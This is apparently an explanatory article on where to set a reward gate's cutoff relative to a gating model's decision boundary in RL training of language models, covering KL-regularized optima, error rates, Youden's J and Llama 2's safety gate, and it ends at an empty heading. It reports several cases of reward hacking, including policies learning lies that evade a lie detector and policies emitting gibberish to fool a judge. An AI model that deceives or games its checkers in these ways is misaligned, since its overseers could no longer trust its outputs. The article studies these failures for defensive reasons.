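# Where to set the cutoff of a reward gate relative to the gating model's decision boundary

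## Gates, boundaries and cutoffs

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a reward function assigns the answer a numerical reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs. A reward gate is a rule in the reward function that gives the main reward only to outputs whose score from a separate gating model falls on the permitted side of a cutoff. The gating model may be a safety classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or a learned reward model.

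Developers use gates when they want to reward one property only if an output also has another. For instance, a developer may want the most helpful of the harmless answers, not an answer whose helpfulness makes up for its harm. The simplest gate gives a fixed reward to every output that passes. Other gates use a piecewise reward, with a different formula on each side of the cutoff, such as a safety score for outputs that fail and a helpfulness score for outputs that pass. In both designs the gating model makes some mistakes, and the cutoff determines which of them receive reward.

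### The reward model and the KL penalty

For many tasks no program can compute how good an answer is, so developers learn the reward from human judgments. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts a reward model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. The result approximates human judgment and has errors of its own. A policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit those errors, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a KL penalty. The penalty is a charge for moving the policy away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. With prompt x, output y, reward r and penalty weight β, the training objective is

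$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read as a prior updated by evidence:

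$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, π*, takes each output's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. This can be proved by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

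To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model produces output A half as often as output B, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies A's probability by e², about 7.4, relative to B's, so A becomes roughly 3.7 times as common as B. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B almost disappears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes β as how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference distribution. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference model can produce. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

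Two properties of the formula matter for gates. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, and any output the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero. Actual training follows the formula only approximately, because it takes a limited number of gradient steps on weights that all prompts share. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a workshop paper on errors in automatic checkers, observes that training also often runs with little or no KL term.

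### Where the verdict switches and where the reward switches

A gating model's nominal boundary is the score at which its verdict changes. For a classifier that outputs a probability of harm, this is normally 0.5. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model whose boundary is a cost of zero. They used two kinds of human label: which of two responses is more harmful, and whether each response is harmful at all. The second label fixes the zero point, because the training loss treats it as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one exactly on the line between safe and unsafe, whose cost is defined as zero. The logistic function converts cost into the modelled probability that a response is harmful. A cost of 0 corresponds to 0.5, a cost of 1 to about 0.73, and a cost of −2.2 to about 0.1.

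The designer chooses the gate's cutoff separately from the decision boundary, so a gate built on this cost model need not switch at zero. To withhold the main reward from any response with a modelled harm probability above 0.1, the designer would set the cutoff at −2.2 and leave the cost model as it is. The boundary results from the labels and loss function used to train the gating model, whereas the cutoff is set in the reward code and can reflect considerations that were not part of that training, such as how much worse it is to reward a harmful answer than to withhold reward from a harmless one.

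Work on safety classifiers already treats the cutoff and the decision boundary as separate. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compared 20 models on Southeast Asian languages, taking each model's confidence from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" where these were available. Their main measure covers the full range of possible thresholds, and they separately report measures that depend on one threshold. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard model that sorts actions into execute, ask a human, or refuse. It lists autonomous, balanced and conservative operating points for a single trained model, which differ only in the threshold separating "execute" from "ask". Refusals are the same at all three because they do not depend on that threshold.

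"Raising the cutoff" is ambiguous because it makes a gate stricter when the score measures safety but more lenient when it measures harm. Tightening a gate means moving its cutoff so that fewer outputs pass, and loosening it means moving the cutoff so that more pass. A gate whose cutoff is stricter than the nominal boundary has a safety margin equal to the distance between the two.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

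A gate can err by letting a bad output through (a false pass) or by stopping an acceptable one (a false block). In an invented batch of 1,000 outputs, 200 are bad and 800 are acceptable, and one gating model scores the batch once. The table compares a strict and a loose cutoff on those scores.

| | Strict cutoff | Loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs blocked | 180 | 120 |
| Bad outputs passed (false passes) | 20 | 80 |
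| Acceptable outputs blocked (false blocks) | 120 | 16 |
| Acceptable outputs passed | 680 | 784 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 2% |
| Share of passing outputs that are bad | 2.9% | 9.3% |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad outputs that the gate blocks, which is 180 of 200 at the strict cutoff. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that are bad, here 180 of 300. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate blocks, here 120 of 800. Precision alone is a poor guide to safety, since the loose cutoff has much better precision but lets through four times as many bad outputs. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, warns in its definition of precision that a guard model can reach a high figure by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

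"False positive" means different things in different literatures. For a safety classifier, a positive is a flagged output, so a false positive is a false block. Verifiers, which automatically check answers in mathematics or programming and reward correct ones, count an accepted answer as a positive, so a false positive is a false pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests such verifiers and uses the second sense. Under that definition, the strict cutoff has a false-positive rate of 10% (20 of 200), whereas the table lists 15%.

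A score is calibrated if, when read as a probability, it matches the observed frequency of the event. In an example from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), about 80% of the responses that a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct. If a harm score is not calibrated, a cutoff of 0.1 only marks a position in a ranking and cannot be read as a 10% chance of harm.

### A cutoff on each output and a budget on the average

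A cutoff applies to every output separately. A budget is an upper limit on the average rate or cost of an unwanted event, and individual outputs may exceed it as long as others compensate. Safe RLHF contains both ideas. Dai and colleagues first write their goal as a limit on each response: maximize the expected reward, subject to a cost of at most zero for every response the policy can give. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replace it with a limit on the expected cost,

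$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0$$

where C is the cost and d is a number the designer sets to control how probable harmful responses are. A multiplier on the cost term then adjusts during training, so that harm weighs more heavily when the policy overspends the budget and less when it has room to spare.

The two limits can give different results for the same set of responses. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies the budget for any d up to 0.4. A gate with its cutoff at zero would still withhold the main reward from the tenth response. Setting d above zero makes the budget stricter, but it still permits a very harmful response if enough harmless ones offset it.

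A designer can also choose a cutoff to meet a limit on bad outputs. If at most 3% of the outputs that pass may be bad, the strict cutoff in the table meets the limit at 2.9%, and the loose one exceeds it at 9.3%. These percentages are for the 1,000 outputs in the table. Whether they hold for later outputs depends on whether the gate filters the outputs of a finished model or is used to train a new one.

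### Why a training gate differs from a filter

A filter checks the outputs of a model that no longer changes. It discards any output it blocks, and the system may then sample another. Korbak and colleagues write the resulting distribution as the original probability multiplied by 1 for permitted outputs and 0 for the rest, which preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs. Because the filter does not affect what the model generates next, error rates measured on one sample remain a fair estimate for the next as long as users send similar prompts.

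A gate in training withholds reward from the outputs it blocks but does not discard them. The policy moves toward outputs that pass, and the gating model then scores a different mix of outputs. The formula for the optimum gives the size of this effect in the invented case. Suppose the strict gate gives a reward of 1 to every passing output and 0 to every blocked one, with β = 0.5, so that training multiplies the weight of every passing output by about 7.4. Out of 1,000 outputs from the new policy, about 945 pass. About 60 are bad, down from 200, and the gate blocks 33 of these and passes 27. The detection rate has fallen from 90% to 55%, although the gating model and the cutoff are unchanged. Training has removed mainly the bad outputs that the gate could recognize, so those it could not recognize make up a larger share of the bad outputs that remain.

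In this idealized case the share of bad outputs among those that pass stays at 2.9%, because every passing output earns the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two accounts of what happens in practice. In one, the trained policy inherits the errors that the base model already made and the checker already accepted. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies those errors. The paper's experiment uses 64 prompts, each with exactly one wrong answer that the checker accepts, and varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. The false-pass rate on fixed outputs is identical in every version, but the paper reports that sharing a wrong answer across prompts can either suppress or amplify exploitation of the checker.

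The gating model can also become less accurate as the policy's outputs change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute this to the training data in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers usually train a reward model on outputs from the starting policy, and the parameters that best fit those outputs are generally not the ones that best fit a later policy's outputs. In their analysis, even unlimited training data from the starting policy would not remove this difference.

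Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to judge mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised its precision on a fixed test set from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. When used as part of the reward, the fine-tuned model failed after about 450 training iterations, as its rewards diverged upward from those of GPT-4o, the stronger model used as a reference. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long runs of meaningless text. The original model, though less accurate, showed no such failure in the same role. A verifier that outputs its verdict without written reasoning also avoided the failure, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout.

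More accurate gating models seem to reduce reward hacking but not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts before training, with a strong judge that agreed on 92%. Real improvement and exploitation of the judge's errors both grew as the training reward rose. The strong judge reduced the exploitation, but the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded material throughout training.

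The decline does not always occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one in which the amount of wrong code accepted by leaky program tests did not grow over 800 training steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own company's judge and found that the gap between its rewards and the truth stayed stable over 25,600 samples from the policy in training. The exception was a set of problems that the base model mostly failed, where the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17.

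Gupta and Joshi also show that if errors occur at random, error rates measured in advance are all a designer needs to know about the gate's effect on the direction of learning. The learning signal is then multiplied by one minus the false-pass rate minus the false-block rate, which is 0.75 for the strict cutoff in the table and 0.58 for the loose one. These rates are not enough when errors are tied to some feature of the output, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Almost all the error rates in their review come from fixed sets of outputs, and they note that nobody has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far such audits understate exploitable false passes. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

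## How the cutoff decides which outputs the policy moves toward

Training moves the policy toward the outputs that earn the most reward, and a gate only restricts which outputs can earn it. If some bad outputs pass the cutoff and earn more than any acceptable output that passes, training makes them more common, even if they were rare at the start. The bad outputs that pass form the false-pass region. Scoring a test set shows how often the starting model's outputs fall in this region. How far the policy moves into it also depends on how much reward the outputs there can earn and how much acceptable outputs can earn.

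The formula for the best policy gives the exact relationship. Suppose that a passing output earns its helpfulness, h, and a blocked output earns 0. Apart from the final division by Z, training multiplies the probability of each passing output by exp(h/β) and leaves each blocked output as it was. The ratio of bad to acceptable outputs after training is therefore

$$\frac{\text{bad}}{\text{acceptable}}=\frac{B+\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{false passes}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{h(y)/\beta}}{A+\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{acceptable passes}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{h(y)/\beta}}$$

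where B is the share of the reference model's outputs that are bad and blocked, and A is the share that are acceptable and blocked. When the designer tightens the gate, some outputs move from the sums into B or A and lose their exponential factor. Blocking more bad outputs lowers the numerator, which is the intended effect. Blocking more acceptable outputs lowers the denominator, which raises the ratio. Since the cutoff acts on a single score, one adjustment often does both.

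False passes can be very rare in a test set and still outnumber acceptable passes after training. Suppose false passes make up a share s of the reference model's outputs, acceptable passes make up a share a, and each false pass receives Δ more reward than each acceptable pass. After training, false passes outnumber acceptable passes if Δ is greater than β log(a/s). If false passes are initially one hundredth as common as acceptable passes, Δ must exceed 4.6 at β = 1 but only 0.46 at β = 0.1.

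Designers tend to judge a cutoff by its mistakes on a fixed set of outputs. In *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, a reward model gave too many false passes when the researchers asked it directly whether a robot had succeeded. They instead required the model's probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8, and false passes fell substantially on 40 trajectories they had labelled by hand. Counting false passes gives each one equal weight, which is reasonable if every passing output earns the same reward, but leaves out the exponential factor in the formula when rewards differ among passing outputs.

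### An example with four kinds of output

In this invented example, a reference model produces four kinds of answer to a prompt. The gating model gives each a safety score between 0 and 1, and its nominal decision boundary is 0.5.

| Kind of output | Share under the reference model | Safety score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Borderline safe | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 |
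| Openly harmful | 0.15 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Harmful but misjudged | 0.05 | 0.60 | 4 |

An output's reward is its helpfulness if it scores above the cutoff and 0 if it is blocked. A cutoff of 0.15 blocks only the openly harmful outputs. With β = 1, the weights after training are 0.50 × e¹ = 1.36 for plain safe outputs, 0.30 × e² = 2.22 for borderline safe ones, 0.15 for openly harmful ones and 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73 for misjudged harmful ones. Harmful outputs therefore rise from 20% of the total before training to about 45% after it (2.88 out of 6.46). The same calculation gives the other results.

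| Cutoff | Harmful outputs blocked | Acceptable outputs blocked | Harmful share after training, β = 1 | Harmful share after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75% | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 37.5% | 63% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 37.5% | 11% | 5% |

Tightening the gate's cutoff from 0.15 to 0.5 raises the harmful share from 45% to 63%. Both cutoffs detect the same 75% of harmful outputs, because no harmful output scores between them, but the stricter one also blocks borderline safe answers, reducing their weight from 2.22 to 0.30. These were the strongest acceptable alternatives to the misjudged harmful answers, which now take a larger share of what remains. The increase depends on how much reward the blocked answers could receive. If borderline answers were only as helpful as plain ones, the same change would raise the harmful share from 57% to 63%.

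At a cutoff of 0.7, the gate blocks every harmful output, but it also blocks the more helpful safe answers, so only plain safe answers earn a reward. The harmful share falls to 11% rather than zero because blocked outputs keep their original weight of 1 while the weights of passing outputs increase.

Halving β doubles every exponent, so the misjudged answers receive a factor of e⁸ (about 2,981) and the borderline safe answers receive e⁴ (about 55). The harmful share rises to 88% and 97% at the two looser cutoffs and falls to 5% at 0.7. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the most helpful group that passes the gate. That group is harmful at the two looser cutoffs and safe at 0.7, so weakening the KL penalty makes the policy more harmful at the looser cutoffs and safer at 0.7.

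Training on helpfulness with no gate would give a harmful share of 75% at β = 1 and 96.7% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, a gate at the nominal boundary does slightly worse than no gate, with a harmful share of 97.4%. The gate removes reward from the openly harmful answers, but the harmful answers it misjudges are equally helpful and take their place, with less competition from safe answers.

### Lie detectors as gates

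In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the cutoff of a gating model and measured what the trained policies did. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question about one or more of them, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. A reply counts as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

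Cundy and Gleave trained their lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. The detector was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, and its inputs were the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the reply. Cundy and Gleave assumed that ordinary labellers prefer a lie they do not recognize, and that an expert reviews any reply the detector flags. An undetected lie therefore earned +2, a truthful reply earned +1, and a detected lie earned −1. If the detector flagged a truthful reply by mistake, the reply still earned +1 because the expert would clear it. In this design, a stricter cutoff requires more expert reviews but does not lower the reward for truthful replies.

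These rewards set the probability that a simulated labeller would choose one reply over the other. The labeller chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. A reward model then learned from these choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. The detector therefore influenced the policy only through its effect on the labels.

Cundy and Gleave moved the detector's cutoff to vary its detection rate from about 35% to 99.8%. They trained policies with two algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO trains the policy on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected replies, so the policy does not generate replies during training. They then used GPT-4o to classify the trained policies' replies to held-out prompts as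 deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

Under GRPO, the share of lies changed abruptly with the detection rate. Policies trained with detection rates above 90% were mostly truthful, but below roughly 70% to 75%, over 85% of replies were lies. Almost all of these lies evaded the detector at the cutoff used in training. Under DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as detection fell and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

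The reward values show that the GRPO policies learned to tell lies that would pass the detector, not simply to lie more often. At a detection rate d, a policy that lied without regard to the detector would earn an average of 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, per lie. Cundy and Gleave calculate this as −0.4 at 80% detection. A truthful reply earns 1, which is more than the average lie whenever d is greater than one third. A policy that could not tell which lies would pass should therefore have been honest at 70% detection, where the average lie earns −0.1. The GRPO policies instead moved toward lies that earned +2.

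Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms mainly to exploration. GRPO compares several of the policy's own replies to the same prompt, so the policy gets direct feedback on which replies score well. DPO has one pair per prompt, which makes it hard to separate the features that evade the detector from the rest of the reply. The DPO policies seem to have picked up the labellers' growing overall preference for lies without learning to tailor individual replies to the detector.

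A high detection rate did not remove the incentive to lie, since undetected lies still received the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to recognize them. They tested this with a second reward model, which was trained directly on the assigned rewards and learned the labelling rule better. With this model, GRPO needed a detection rate roughly 15 percentage points higher before the policy became honest. At 88% detection, the second model recognized about 35% of undetected lies, and the policy lied in about a quarter of its replies. At 70% detection, it recognized about 55%, and the policy lied in about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this modest change in recognition fully explains the large change in behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a detection rate that is high enough for one reward model may be too low for a better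 one.

The KL weight, β, mattered most near the transition. At a detection rate of about 70%, GRPO policies became almost entirely honest as β increased, but at values below 0.05 about 90% of their replies were undetected lies. At about 90% detection, β had much less effect. For DPO it made no significant difference. The GRPO results are roughly what we would expect from the four-group example if the reward model has learned to recognize a false-pass region. A weak KL penalty lets the policy move into that region, while a strong one keeps the policy near an honest reference model. If the reward model has not learned to recognize the region, its scores don't push the policy there at any β.

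Cundy and Gleave also compared the detector's scores for the trained policies with its scores for the replies in the dataset. The GRPO policy trained at 95% detection lied in 8% of its replies, and its scores closely resembled those of truthful replies. The policy trained at 57% detection lied in 93% of its replies. Nearly all of its scores were on the permitted side of the training cutoff, but many were well above the scores of truthful replies. A stricter cutoff could still have caught many of this policy's lies, though with more false positives.

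In a preliminary variant, the labelling process used the detector's labels without expert review, so a truthful reply that the detector flagged earned −1. Tightening the cutoff therefore took reward away from acceptable alternatives, as in the four-group example. The share of lies fell as the detection rate rose toward 90%, then increased between 90% and 100%, where the detector flagged many truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these false positives gave the reward model more information about how the detector worked. Taking reward away from truthful replies would also move the policy toward lying, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The increase may also be largely due to chance, since one policy at 95% detection lied far more than the others.

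The transition would probably occur at a different point in other settings. The study used one dataset, and its simulated labellers considered only whether a reply was true and whether the detector had flagged it. Real labellers would also care how well a reply answered the question, which DolusChat does not measure. The detector's training data and the policy's prompts came from the same distribution. The largest policy had 8 billion parameters, and a comparison with models of 1 and 3 billion showed no clear trend. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have more accurate detectors, which would make high detection rates easier to reach. They also expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies, which would raise the detection rate needed for an honest policy. They note that developers of reasoning models now use very small KL weights, so those developers may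 not have the protection that β gave here.

### Detection rate minus false-positive rate

If every passing output earns the same reward, Youden's index (J), which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, summarizes much of a cutoff's effect on training. J is the same as Gupta and Joshi's multiplier for random errors. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, it was 0.75 for the strict cutoff and 0.58 for the loose one. A perfect gate has J = 1, a gate that blocks at random has J = 0, and a gate that blocks acceptable outputs more often than bad ones has a negative J.

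Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO when errors occur at random. An acceptable output passes with probability one minus the false-block rate, and a bad output passes with probability equal to the false-pass rate. With a reward of 1 for passing, the difference between their average rewards is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, before using them. If p is the probability that the policy produces a bad output and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

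$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

When p is between 0 and 1, everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so bad outputs become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. Without a KL penalty, any positive J eventually leads to the same endpoint, and errors only slow the approach.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

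| J | False-pass rate | False-block rate | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy collapsed when J was negative, barely changed when it was zero, and improved at every positive value. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy gates would eventually have matched the perfect one.

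At J = 0.3, false passes did more damage than false blocks, and the equation gives a possible reason. When the model solves only 13% of problems, a gate that passes 70% of wrong programs produces much more variable rewards than one that passes none. Its σ is about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the other gate, so the policy learns less than half as fast with it. The comparison reverses as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, because the gate with only false passes gives nearly every output the same reward and its σ approaches zero. Which error does more damage therefore depends partly on how often the policy is already right.

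*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another study of random errors in code training, gives weaker evidence on this question. It reports the peak average test reward for each of 25 combinations of error rates. The peak was 0.878 with 50% false passes and 5% false blocks, 0.896 with 5% false passes and 50% false blocks, and 0.781 with both at 50%. Nearly all the settings were run only once, and the paper warns that such differences don't show that avoiding one kind of error is generally better. Gupta and Joshi describe the practical advice as unsettled, with some researchers recommending few false passes and others the highest J.

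With a KL penalty, J affects where the policy ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the reference model. Its share of bad outputs is then below the reference model's if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. A cutoff with a low positive J can therefore leave an excess of bad outputs that longer training will not remove.

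Each cutoff corresponds to a point on the gating model's ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. J is the curve's height at that point above the diagonal, which represents random guessing. In the batch of 1,000, moving from the loose to the strict cutoff blocks another 60 of the 200 bad outputs and another 104 of the 800 acceptable ones. This raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 13, so J rises by 0.17.

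Tightening the cutoff raises J as long as the newly blocked outputs contain a higher proportion of bad ones than the batch does. Here, 37% of the newly blocked outputs are bad, compared with 20% of the batch. If the scores are calibrated, J is highest when the cutoff equals the overall proportion of bad outputs. For this batch, that would be a harm probability of 0.2, stricter than the usual nominal boundary of 0.5.

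J rises and falls in the same way for Cundy and Gleave's detector. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of lies, for a J of 0.68. At 1%, it caught about 91%, for a J of 0.90. At 25%, it caught 99.8%, but J fell to about 0.75.

### When a positive J is not enough

The rule that a positive J reduces bad outputs depends on every passing output earning the same reward. Under that condition it also holds for the exact formula with a KL penalty. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, a gate that pays 1 for passing multiplies the ratio of bad to acceptable outputs by

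$$\frac{(1-d)\,e^{1/\beta}+d}{(1-f)\,e^{1/\beta}+f}$$

which is less than 1 exactly when d is greater than f. Applied to the four-group example at β = 1, such a gate would lower the harmful share from 20% to 12%, 15% and 11% at the three cutoffs.

When passing outputs are instead rewarded according to their helpfulness, cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.5 raise the harmful share to 45% and 63%, although J is positive at both. Ranking the cutoffs by J also gives the wrong order. J is 0.75 at a cutoff of 0.15, 0.375 at 0.5 and 0.625 at 0.7, so choosing the highest J would select the loosest gate, even though the strictest gate has a harmful share of only 11%. Cundy and Gleave's results show the same limitation in trained models. Their detector had a J of nearly 0.7 in the range where GRPO produced mostly lies, because an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth.

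The other condition is that errors occur at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied systematic errors, which depend on the content of the output, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer, and added errors to the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed learning but left final accuracy similar, as Rad and colleagues would predict. Systematic false blocks usually had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever feature caused the rejection. Systematic false passes stopped the improvement early or, in some cases, drove accuracy close to zero.

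In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed, so nearly every output earned the same reward and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the correct value or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-pass rate, but the trained models did worse, particularly the larger one. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy toward consistent overestimates or underestimates, whereas errors on the two sides of the original range had balanced one another. Tightening did harm here even though the checker rejected no additional correct answers, unlike in the four-group example, where it does harm by removing acceptable rivals.

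Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept any output containing a chosen phrase, and repeated the experiment with many phrases. The results depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and on its conditional advantage, meaning whether outputs containing it were more or less accurate than the average output for the same problem. A common phrase associated with poor answers led to collapse, because rewarding it reinforced the poor answers. A common phrase associated with good answers led only to a plateau. A rare phrase associated with poor answers usually faded, since the reward for correct answers worked against it. These experiments used artificial errors on a simple task, but they show why two gates with the same error rates can produce very different policies.

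Some false passes have little effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which Gupta and Joshi cite as a case without growing exploitation, Zhang (2026) trained the same small coding model on 250 tasks with two different rewards. One reward used the tasks' original, leaky tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred additional tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. In the main model family, about half of the false passes were programs with real errors, and the rest involved disputes over the tests themselves.

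In Zhang's experiment, the share of false passes was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong programs. This fits the account of the false-pass region, because wrong programs that passed received no more reward than correct ones. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. The most important difference between this experiment and a gate that rewards helpfulness is that the latter's false passes can receive more reward than its correct passes.

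The strength of selection matters even without training. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that draw N candidate answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. Accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N times the average false-pass rate, compared with a verifier that rejects just as many correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. With a 1% false-pass rate and five candidates, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. With 100 candidates, the bound no longer limits the loss, and false passes set a ceiling on the success rate that further sampling cannot raise. Lowering β in training likewise strengthens selection while the set of errors stays fixed, so an error rate that is harmless under light selection may be serious under heavy selection.

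Whether a policy finds a false-pass region also depends on the policy and the length of training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another, ten training runs against the same kind of judge differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a cutoff is safe. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

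## Rewards that switch between a safety model and a helpfulness model

Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat dialogue models, released in 2023, with a reward that switched between two learned reward models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that a single reward model has difficulty judging both helpfulness and safety well because the two sometimes conflict. They therefore trained a separate model for each, using human comparisons collected under different guidelines. The safety model also served as the gating model, with a cutoff of 0.15.

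### Llama 2's rule

Each reward model outputs an unbounded number, which the logistic function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean safer or more helpful responses. Touvron and colleagues also tagged the training prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. For a response g to a prompt p, with safety score R_s and helpfulness score R_h, the combined score is

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ is tagged or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

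On a tagged prompt, the reward is always the response's safety score. On an untagged prompt, the reward is the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.15, and the safety score otherwise. The cutoff therefore matters only on untagged prompts, where it guards against unsafe responses to requests that look ordinary.

Three operations turn the combined score into the training reward. The logit function, log(x/(1 − x)), reverses the logistic function and restores the unbounded scale, on which 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.15 becomes −1.73. Whitening then rescales the results, normally by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Finally, the KL penalty comes off:

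$$R(g\mid p)=\mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(g\mid p))\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g\mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g\mid p)\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy and π_0 is the model it started from. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stabilizing training and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. They set β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and to 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. They optimized this reward for 200 to 400 iterations with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Earlier rounds of training had used only rejection sampling, which generates several answers to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one.

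Below the cutoff, the reward depends on the safety score. A score of 0.05 gives a reward of −2.94 before whitening and a score of 0.14 gives −1.82, so training pushes the policy toward the cutoff. Above the cutoff, the safety score has no effect, so an untagged response with a score of 0.16 gets the same reward as an equally helpful one with a score of 0.99.

### A precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55

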